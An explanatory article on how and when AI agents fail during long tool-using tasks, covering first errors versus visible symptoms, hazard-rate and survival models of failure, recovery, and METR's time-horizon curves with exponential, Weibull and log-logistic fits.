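# Where AI agents fail in long tasks, and how training changes it

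## What does it mean to say that an agent failed at a particular step?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, for example to run a command, open a web page or edit a file. *PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop, in the form most papers use. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, the environment executes the call and returns the result as text, called an observation, and the observation is added to the text the model works from on the next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a preset maximum number of turns, called its interaction budget. Each turn of the loop is a step. A run is one complete attempt at the task, and papers usually call the record of it a trajectory.

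The harness is the program that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what happened. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

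Everything the model can take into account at once has to fit in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a developer documentation page, compares it to working memory. The instructions, the model's earlier turns and every tool result all take up room there. The company's current models hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and near the limit software can replace older parts of a conversation with a summary. Mistakes stay in the window too, so a wrong conclusion from step 2 is usually still part of the model's input at step 20.

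Two kinds of training are common for agents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates recorded runs by an expert, often a stronger model. Training raises the probability of the reasoning and tool calls in the recording, while the tools' replies serve only as context. This gives guidance at every step, though Du and colleagues note that it can tie the model to one path where several would have worked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward, often an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the whole run succeeded. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt one task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Training then makes the model's choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Some recipes use both kinds in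 sequence. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates simulated work environments for agents, starts with imitation of filtered runs and continues with GRPO on outcome scores.

An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between the steps of a run. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives every turn in a run the same credit, so it rewards harmful turns in successful runs and penalizes useful turns in failed ones. Such training won't necessarily improve all steps by the same amount. Checking whether it does requires identifying where a run went wrong, which is difficult.

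### From first mistake to visible sign

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work at a command line, uses "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the outcome of the run. The distinction is necessary because 71% of the successful runs in the study contained at least one error from which the agent recovered.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as wrong if it meets three conditions. The step has to commit the agent to something (just reading a file does not count), it has to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and it has to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake is the earliest step that meets all three. Meeting the last condition does not mean the run will fail, because a later step can offset the error.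 Recovery means that the run solves the task despite the mistake.

The decisive error, by contrast, is identified in hindsight. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest mistake in a failed run that, if replaced with a correct action, would have let the run succeed. But this thought experiment also corrects all later actions, so fixing almost any early mistake would save the run, even one the agent had already repaired. Read literally, the definition would nearly always pick the first mistake. In practice, three human experts looked for the most serious mistake in each run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhao and colleagues have annotators look at the whole run and mark the error that determined its failure, without using the thought experiment. This error need not be the first.

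Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no successful repair. It is an empirical label, and nobody has shown that repair was impossible. The visible sign is the first output or message that shows something has gone wrong, though some failed runs never produce one.

In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues describe, these moments lie far apart. The agent, GPT-5 in a harness called Terminus2, had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it issued a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, the shell command for changing folders. The command printed nothing and the agent stayed where it was. (Probably the search found nothing and the shell "moved" to the current folder, which does not count as an error.) The decisive error was that the agent carried on as if it were inside the repository. By step 6 it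 was starting to lay out the site in the wrong folder, and it never went back to check, so the annotators marked step 6 as the point of lock-in. In steps 7 to 22 it wrote page after page without an error message. Git returned an error, "not a git repository", only at step 23, when the agent told it to register the finished files.

So the agent had four steps in which it could still repair the mistake, followed by 17 in which the run could no longer be saved but appeared to be going well. Zhao and colleagues call the first interval the fix window and the second the observability lag.

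Annotators could disagree even about this clear case. `cd` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent's reading of step 2 was excusable given what it had seen. An annotator who applied the rule of Rahman and colleagues might not count it as a mistake, and might place the first mistake a few steps later, where the agent began writing files without checking its location. Lock-in at step 6 also means only that the agent did not repair the error afterward. It could in principle have moved its files to the right folder after the message at step 23.

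The visible sign can also come before lock-in, while the agent still has a chance to use it. In another of the command-line runs, an agent setting up a shared folder got the message "sudo: not found" at its first step. The message meant only that a program was missing, but the agent made its decisive error by concluding that it lacked permission. It then built the folder in the wrong place, under the home directory, and carefully verified the folder's settings.

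The fault that leads to a failure often comes before the step that people call decisive. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace 88 failed runs from the collection of Zhang and colleagues back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. This fault matched the human label in 40 runs. In 37 it came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it. In the other 11 it came later, mostly because the humans had marked an error that the agents later fixed. Those 11 cases were reviewed by hand, but the paper reports no wider human check of the model's annotations, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

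In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point. Those runs went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions. Instead of looking for one decisive step, *FALAT* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, searches for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have produced the right answer. Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. Wang and colleagues noticed that in 26 of 58 runs by one multi-agent system, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25.

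### Late symptoms and late errors

"The agent failed late" can therefore mean either that the agent made an error late or that an early error showed up late. In the `cd` run, the message arrives at step 23, so anyone who reads the log from the bottom will put the failure there. But nothing was wrong with the command at step 23, and the mistake had happened 21 steps earlier. If an agent instead built the site in the right folder and then deleted it at step 23 with a careless clean-up command, the error itself would be late. At a glance, the two logs would look alike, with 22 quiet steps and a break at the next one. More care at step 23 would have prevented the deletion but not the `cd` mistake, which needed a quick check of the current folder at step 3.

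Real runs contain many of both. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 wrong steps into fresh faults and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh faults made up 58% of the wrong steps in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. By those figures, a plain count of wrong steps by position would badly overstate how often agents make fresh faults near the end. The sorting is rough, though, because two judge models agreed on it only moderately (a score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a late wrong step has more earlier ones that a judge could name as its cause.

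Automatic diagnosis has the same difficulty. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive step and warns that the step where a symptom appears may only be the consequence of an earlier error. According to *FALAT*, language models that judge failed runs often mistake the step where the symptom appears for the decisive one. Readers of a study that reports late failures therefore need to check whether its annotators, human or machine, marked the original error or a later symptom.

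### Step number and fraction of the run

Whether an error counts as late also depends on how its position is measured. A study can give the position as a step number or divide that number by the length of the run. Wang and colleagues do both for the distance between the original fault and its symptom, and get a median of 5.5 steps, or 0.67 of the run. The delay seems short in steps but long as a fraction because 59 of the 88 runs came from a system whose typical run lasted about nine steps.

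Another problem with fractions is that failure changes the length of a run. A task that needs twenty operations can take eighty once failed attempts pile up, so a mistake at operation 15 is three quarters of the way through the planned work but less than a fifth of the way through the actual run. In another case from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions, so the agent had made its mistake by about the 17th, in the first fifth of the run. If the harness had stopped the agent after 34 actions, the same mistake would have come halfway through.

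Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, use another scale, the turn number divided by the interaction budget. If an agent finishes at turn 10 of an allowed 40, its final step is at 0.25 on this scale. Step numbers are useful for questions about how much text and history have built up. The fraction of the run is usually better for questions about the stage of the work, such as setting up or checking the result, unless failure has lengthened the run.

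### What training might change

The table uses invented numbers to compare a base model, meaning the model before the training under study, with three versions that training might produce. Each run is divided into an early, a middle and a late stretch. In each stretch, 20% of the base model's runs that have not yet failed contain an error that causes them to fail. This probability, counted only among runs that have not already failed, is called a hazard rate.

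| | Early | Middle | Late | Runs that fail | Share of failures that start late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 49% | 26% |
| Equal fall everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| Fall in the early stretch only | 5% | 20% | 20% | 39% | 39% |
| Early fall, late rise | 5% | 20% | 30% | 47% | 49% |

All three trained models succeed more often than the base model, and in all three a larger share of the remaining failures starts late. This is true even of the model that improved equally everywhere, because more of its runs reach the late part. A better score with later failures could therefore mean that training lowered the error rate everywhere, lowered it mainly at some steps, or lowered it in one part of the run and raised it in another (relocation). To tell these apart, we have to compare error rates for the same part of a run before and after training.

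Zhu and colleagues came close to that by comparing how small models acted from identical states before and after reinforcement learning. Training mostly improved recovery from errors and actions in later turns, while early actions were no better than the base model's and sometimes worse.

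## If every step is equally risky, when should failures come?

To tell whether an agent fails unusually late, we need to know when it would fail if every step were equally risky. Suppose a task has N necessary steps, the agent gets each one right with the same probability p, and any error ruins the run. The run then succeeds with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.99, an agent gets through 10 steps 90% of the time and through 100 steps 37% of the time. As Wang and colleagues note, its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

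### Step accuracy and task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level s. They call this length the horizon, H. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p),

rounded up to a whole step. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99 this is 0.693 / 0.01005, or 69 steps. Someone who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time gets only about 22 steps from it.

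When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to −q, where q = 1 − p is the error rate. The horizon at 50% success is then roughly 0.69 / q, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same half-point gain in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 80.5% lengthens the horizon from 3.1 steps to 3.2, while going from 99% to 99.5% lengthens it from 69 to 138. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

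The paper offers the formula only as an illustration. The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself and that its accuracy is constant and independent across steps, so step 90 is as easy as step 2 whatever happened in between. The paper's own experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy, since models made more errors as a task went on.

Real agents can do much better or worse than pᴺ predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of calls to software services, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did each one alone. If segments failed independently, it would finish a chain of 20 about 35% of the time, but it finished 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from lenient grading, because a chain's grade depends mainly on its last segment. The rest is probably because failures cluster, so an agent that completes the early segments of a chain tends to complete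 the later ones too. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted. It solved 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent failures it would solve 33.0% of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%.

*Beyond pass@1* also attributes its gap to correlated errors, but clustering by itself would raise the success rate above pᴺ. If an agent fails each of two steps in 10% of runs, 81% of runs are clean when the errors are independent, and 90% are clean when the errors always hit the same runs. For success to fall below pᴺ, the steps themselves have to be harder in longer tasks, which isn't always the case. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, and the error rate per move stayed nearly the same as the puzzle grew. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, calls independent compounding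 "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and this section uses it that way, to show what equal risk would look like.

### Where the first errors fall

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at step t when the event counted is a run's first error. Whatever the pattern of risk, the chance of getting through N steps without an error is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × ... × (1 − h(N)).

The hazard of a first error, h(t), counts only runs with no errors so far, whereas a plain error rate also counts runs that have already gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues, for example, count a step as correct if the agent updates its previous answer correctly, even if that answer was already wrong. When every step is equally risky and independent of the others, the two measures are equal, and h(t) = q throughout.

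For the first error to come at step t, the agent has to get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹. Each step therefore collects slightly fewer first errors than the step before, simply because fewer runs reach it. Among runs that fail within N steps, the probability becomes

q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ / (1 − pᴺ), for t from 1 to N.

Statisticians call this a truncated geometric distribution. Its average, M, takes a short argument. If runs could go on forever, the first error would come at step 1/q on average. A run that gets through all N steps cleanly would still need another 1/q steps on average, because a constant risk doesn't depend on how long the run has lasted. So

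1/q = (1 − pᴺ) × M + pᴺ × (N + 1/q),

and solving for M gives

M = 1/q − N × pᴺ / (1 − pᴺ).

Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error is fatal, and training cuts the error rate at every step from 5% to 0.5%. Before training, 0.6% of runs succeed (0.95¹⁰⁰), and the failed runs end at about step 19 on average. After training, about 61% succeed, and the failed runs end at about step 46 on average. The remaining failures come much later even though training reduced the error rate equally at every step.

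| Error rate at every step | Runs that succeed | Average first error in failed runs | Failed runs with first error after step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | step 19 | 7% |
| 2% | 13% | step 35 | 27% |
| 1% | 37% | step 42 | 38% |
| 0.5% | 61% | step 46 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 90% | step 50 | 49% |

At an error rate of 5% per step, half of all runs have failed by step 14, so hardly any are left to fail late. At 0.1%, nearly every run reaches the late steps, and first errors are spread almost evenly over the task.

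If the risk is constant, the average first error can't come after the midpoint, step 50.5. A later average would be evidence that later steps are riskier. For example, if the error rate were 0.1% in the first 50 steps and 0.9% in the last 50, success would again be about 61%, but the average first error would come at about step 68. That still wouldn't tell us whether training had caused the difference or the base model already had it.

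*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to solve math problems with a calculator. It measures the position of the first error as a fraction of the run, counting only runs with an error, and treats a later first error as a sign of better reasoning. In the 100-step example, this measure would rise from 0.19 to 0.46. The agent would be better, but the measure wouldn't show which steps had improved.

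Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Error Frontier*, train agents with extra teaching at a point in the run where the agent, asked again, tends to prefer a different action. In failed runs, this point moved later during training in seven of eight combinations of model and environment. They read the shift as consistent with a growing "mastered prefix", an opening part of the task that the agent has learned to do reliably, but rightly caution that the failed runs and the mix of tasks change during training. The teaching point isn't always the first error, but if it tends to mark the first serious difficulty, it would also move later if the agent improved equally at every step. They also found such points less often as training went on in six of the eight combinations, which equal improvement could explain too.

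### Comparing the same steps before and after training

Counting late failures doesn't help. Here are 1,000 runs of the 100-step task at each of the two error rates.

| Steps | Before: runs still error-free | Before: first errors | Before: rate | After: runs still error-free | After: first errors | After: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 401 | 40% | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |
| 51–60 | 77 | 31 | 40% | 778 | 38 | 4.9% |
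| 91–100 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 637 | 31 | 4.9% |

After training, the share of error-free runs that made their first error fell from 40% to 4.9% in every block. The number of first errors in the last ten steps rose from 4 to 31, but this doesn't indicate a new weakness at the end of the task, because 637 runs got that far without an error after training, compared with only 10 before.

The hazard fell by the same proportion in every block, so this improvement was uniform. In real data, the same comparison would show relocation as a rise in hazard in some blocks.

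Whether an improvement is uniform depends somewhat on the scale. If training cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% in the setup steps and from 4% to 2% in later steps, it halves both rates, but the setup steps improve by ten percentage points and the later steps by two. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, usually compares ratios. Relocation doesn't have this problem, because an error rate that rises on one scale also rises on the other.

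A statistical model can unintentionally assume that training affects risk equally at every step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and estimates the risk that an agent ends its episode by making a "claim". Its regression gives each step its own baseline risk and properly handles agents that reach step 20 without a claim, counting them as at risk until then. But each experimental condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every step. If someone used this form to study training, it would assume that any improvement was uniform across steps. To detect whether training moves failures to different steps, the model has to let the effect of training vary by step.

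The base model's rate for steps 91 to 100 in the table is also imprecise because it is based on only 10 runs. Four errors in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The worse the base model, the less researchers can learn about late steps from its own runs. They can get around this by starting both models from the same point in the middle of a run, as Zhu and colleagues did.

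The tasks also have to be equally hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.5% per step, and half are hard, with 10%. Training halves both rates. The hazard across all tasks falls from 5.3% to 2.6% at step 1, but rises from 0.56% to 0.63% at step 51. Before training, almost no runs of hard tasks lasted that long, so nearly all the surviving runs were on easy tasks. After training, enough hard runs survive to push the combined rate up. The combined data would make it look as if risk had moved to later steps, even though it halved at every step of each task.

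The same step can have a higher error rate in a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple arithmetic. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were the same as a complete 24-step chain. Among runs with no earlier error, the model's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of this difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Comparing late steps in long tasks with early steps in short ones would therefore mix the effect of a step's position with the effect of the task's length.

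Zhao also proves that success rates alone usually aren't enough to detect such effects. If longer versions of a task have lower success rates, some pattern of per-step risk, the same for short and long versions, always fits the results exactly. Testing whether that pattern is true requires recording whether each run was still correct at a fixed intermediate step. Zhao ran every chain eight times at each length and compared the two lengths chain by chain, which cancels differences in difficulty between chains. The same pairing would work for comparing a model before and after training.

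### When agents can recover

The analysis so far assumes that any error is fatal, but agents often recover. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Better recovery raises the success rate without making errors rarer, so it can be mistaken for better step accuracy.

Wang and colleagues show this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. In matrix form, with the current state in the rows and the next in the columns:

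| | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by itself N times gives the probability of each state after N steps. Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration rather than estimating them from real agents. With these values and a clean start, 100 steps give the following:

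| Recovery rate r | Runs that never made an error | Runs that end clean | Runs that have not failed | Average step of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 11% | 43 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 23% | 31% | 46 |
| 0.10 | 4.8% | 36% | 44% | 47 |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 58% | 64% | 48 |
| 0.50 | 4.8% | 73% | 77% | 49 |

The strict measure of success is the share of runs that end with no uncorrected errors, because a run with an uncorrected error may still produce a wrong result. Recovery alone raises that share from 4.8% to 73%. It doesn't change how many runs make at least one error (95%) or when the first error comes in those runs (about step 28 on average).

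A contaminated run eventually fails with probability b / (r + b), and otherwise recovers. In a long task, the risk of failing at each step therefore settles at roughly q × b / (r + b). With r = 0.25, this risk is 0.5%, the same as the error rate of the trained agent in the earlier example. The share of runs that haven't failed is also similar (64%, against 61% for the trained agent). You therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether an agent errs on 3% of steps and usually recovers, or errs on 0.5% and never recovers.

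Recovery also shifts the first error and the final failure in opposite directions. As r goes from 0 to 0.25, the average step at which failed runs finally fail moves later, from 43 to 48. The average first error in those same runs moves slightly earlier, from about step 26 to about step 24, because a run that goes wrong early has more time left in which to fail. Two studies of the same training could therefore report opposite shifts if one measured the first error and the other measured the final failure.

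The three-state model is an absorbing Markov chain, which engineers have long used to model software reliability. "Absorbing" means that a run cannot leave the failed state once it enters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits such chains to records of agent runs, with more detailed states and success as a second endpoint. These chains assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and is the same at step 5 as at step 95. The paper includes statistical checks of these assumptions and recommends splitting the data when the assumptions fail. So far it has tested the method on controlled simulations. Unless the data are split by position, a fitted chain would average early and late steps together and miss any shift in where failures occur.

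If agents can recover from errors, comparing runs before and after training requires measuring both the error rate (how often a run that is on track goes wrong) and the recovery rate (how often a run that has gone wrong gets back on track) for each part of the run. Training could lower the overall hazard of failure by raising the recovery rate late in a run, even if the error rate there stayed the same or rose.

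## Does the risk of failure stay constant as tasks get longer?

If the risk per step is constant, success rates should fall predictably as tasks get longer. Much of the data for checking this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

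### How METR measures time horizons

Until November 2026 METR used a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. An agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

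In a research note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results. If a task takes a human time t, the predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ).

This is a log-logistic curve. Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

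METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

Early in 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few long tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

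### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that these success rates looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is

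0.5ᵗᐟʰ.

If the risk of failure stays constant, the success rate follows the compounding formula pᴺ, with N counting the minutes a task would take a human instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon by the horizon formula. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Judging by eye, Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the results of six models about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

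Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The second inference is weak, because an agent that makes many mistakes but fixes most of them can also fail at a constant rate, as in the three-state model of clean, contaminated and failed runs.

Human results didn't fit a constant risk of failure. People succeeded about 50% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, 12 hours is eight half-lives, so only 0.4% of attempts should succeed. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, the figure for four half-lives, so it understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

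The constant-hazard curve has also fit fairly well outside METR's suite. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 50 problems from a website of computational mathematics puzzles and measured each problem's length by the times of its five fastest human solvers. They sorted each model's problems into six groups by length and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' success rates. The median R² across 22 model configurations was 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit), but GPT-5.1's was only 0.47. Six points are easy to fit, and the fit leaves out groups in which a model solved nothing. More importantly, Holmes and Schmitt point out that these problems usually require finding one mathematical idea, after which little work remains. An exponential curve can therefore fit tasks that aren't long chains of equally risky steps.

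### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It gives the success rate on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

and the hazard rate as

(k/λ) × (t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹.

The scale λ stretches or compresses the whole curve, so a larger λ means longer horizons. (Some accounts define λ as a rate, so a smaller value means longer horizons.) The shape k determines whether the hazard changes over time. At k = 1 the second factor disappears, the hazard is constant, and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for parts that wear out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so a run that has lasted a while is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

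Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord summarizes the values as clustering around 0.6, although those for the strongest models range up to about 0.9. For humans, k was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the length doubles, and at 0.37 it falls by 35%.

The table gives the success rates these values imply when the 50% horizon is the same.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
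|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The 22% in the last row agrees with the human success rate at 12 hours that puzzled Ord.

Ord accepted the result within weeks, conceding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably have no constant half-life. A better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model persuaded Ord.

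The Weibull curve isn't clearly the right one, though. Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better, and in METR's comparison the two predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well. But they differ greatly at the extremes. The 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve, and as Ord says, we can't tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

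The hazard falls on long tasks under both curves, so that conclusion doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull. With β = 1, the hazard under METR's curve is 1/(h + t), which falls as t grows.

### What improved from one model to the next

Hamilton found that k barely changed as models improved over the years, and that nearly all of the progress came from a larger scale, λ. In a Weibull curve, changing only the scale multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every length. With k = 0.6, doubling λ cuts the hazard by 34% at both the tenth minute and the thousandth. Taken at face value, newer models' risk of failure has fallen by the same proportion at every point in a task.

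Two other findings support this. METR's first paper estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, as they would if the whole success curve stretched toward longer tasks. METR later fitted all models with the same slope β, so that their curves could differ only by such a stretch. This predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate slope for each model. That doesn't prove the slopes are identical, since fitting them separately also adds noise, but any differences seem too small to help prediction.

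However, if a success curve stretches so that every horizon doubles, the hazard has halved at all times only if it is constant. Forethought, a research organization, published a version of Ord's half-life essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), with an added argument that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. But in a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon 3.2 times as long, and in a log-logistic curve, a stretch doesn't lower the hazard by the same factor at all times.

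The next table shows how the hazard changes when the 50% horizon doubles from one hour to two and the curve keeps its shape. The log-logistic column uses β = 1, which is almost exactly the slope implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes.

| Point in the task (human time) | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | falls 50% | falls 34% | falls 50% |
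| After 1 hour | falls 50% | falls 34% | falls 33% |
| After 8 hours | falls 50% | falls 34% | falls 10% |

The curve that fits slightly better implies that most of the progress came early in the task, while the other implies that it was spread evenly. The evidence for a uniform fall therefore depends on which curve is chosen, and the two fit the data almost equally well.

Results for individual models are even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be unusually low, like the human value. The fit gave it about the same k as other agents, which Ord found puzzling and attributed to noise. The apparent change in the shape of Claude Opus 4.6's curve came mostly from a few failures on very easy tasks, to which the log-logistic curve is especially sensitive. METR estimated its horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success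 and 70 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about ten to one, compared with four to one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizons became 9 hours and a little over 2 hours.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

All of these fits combine many tasks, so the combined hazard can fall even if the hazard in each task is constant. For example, if half the tasks carry a 2% risk of failure at each step and the other half 20%, runs of the harder tasks drop out sooner and the combined risk falls toward 2%.

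| Steps completed | Runs still going | Share of these on easy tasks | Average risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 46% | 88% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 34% | 98% | 2.3% |

The average risk falls by almost four fifths, even though no individual run becomes safer. The same thing happens when researchers compare separate tasks of different lengths, as METR does. If tasks of every length are half easy and half hard, the success rates at each length match the "runs still going" column. A Weibull curve through the values for 1 step and 20 steps then has a k of about 0.74. Someone who saw only that curve might wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

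Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay, noting that some tasks may be harder per minute than others and that averaging over them would hide a constant hazard within each. These differences appear to be large in METR's data. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If all tasks of that length were equally hard for it, it would have a 50% chance of passing each attempt, and six attempts at the same task would all have the same result about 3% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt on another third. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, while the kind of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

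Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Success rates therefore barely drop over that range, and a hazard calculated from them would be close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes and then climb again. This is probably because the suite's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its 2-minute ones, rather than because agents almost stop failing during that part of a task.

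Errors in the human times also flatten the curve and push k down. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks listed as long are really shorter, which raises the success rate at the long end, and some listed as short are really longer, which lowers it at the short end.

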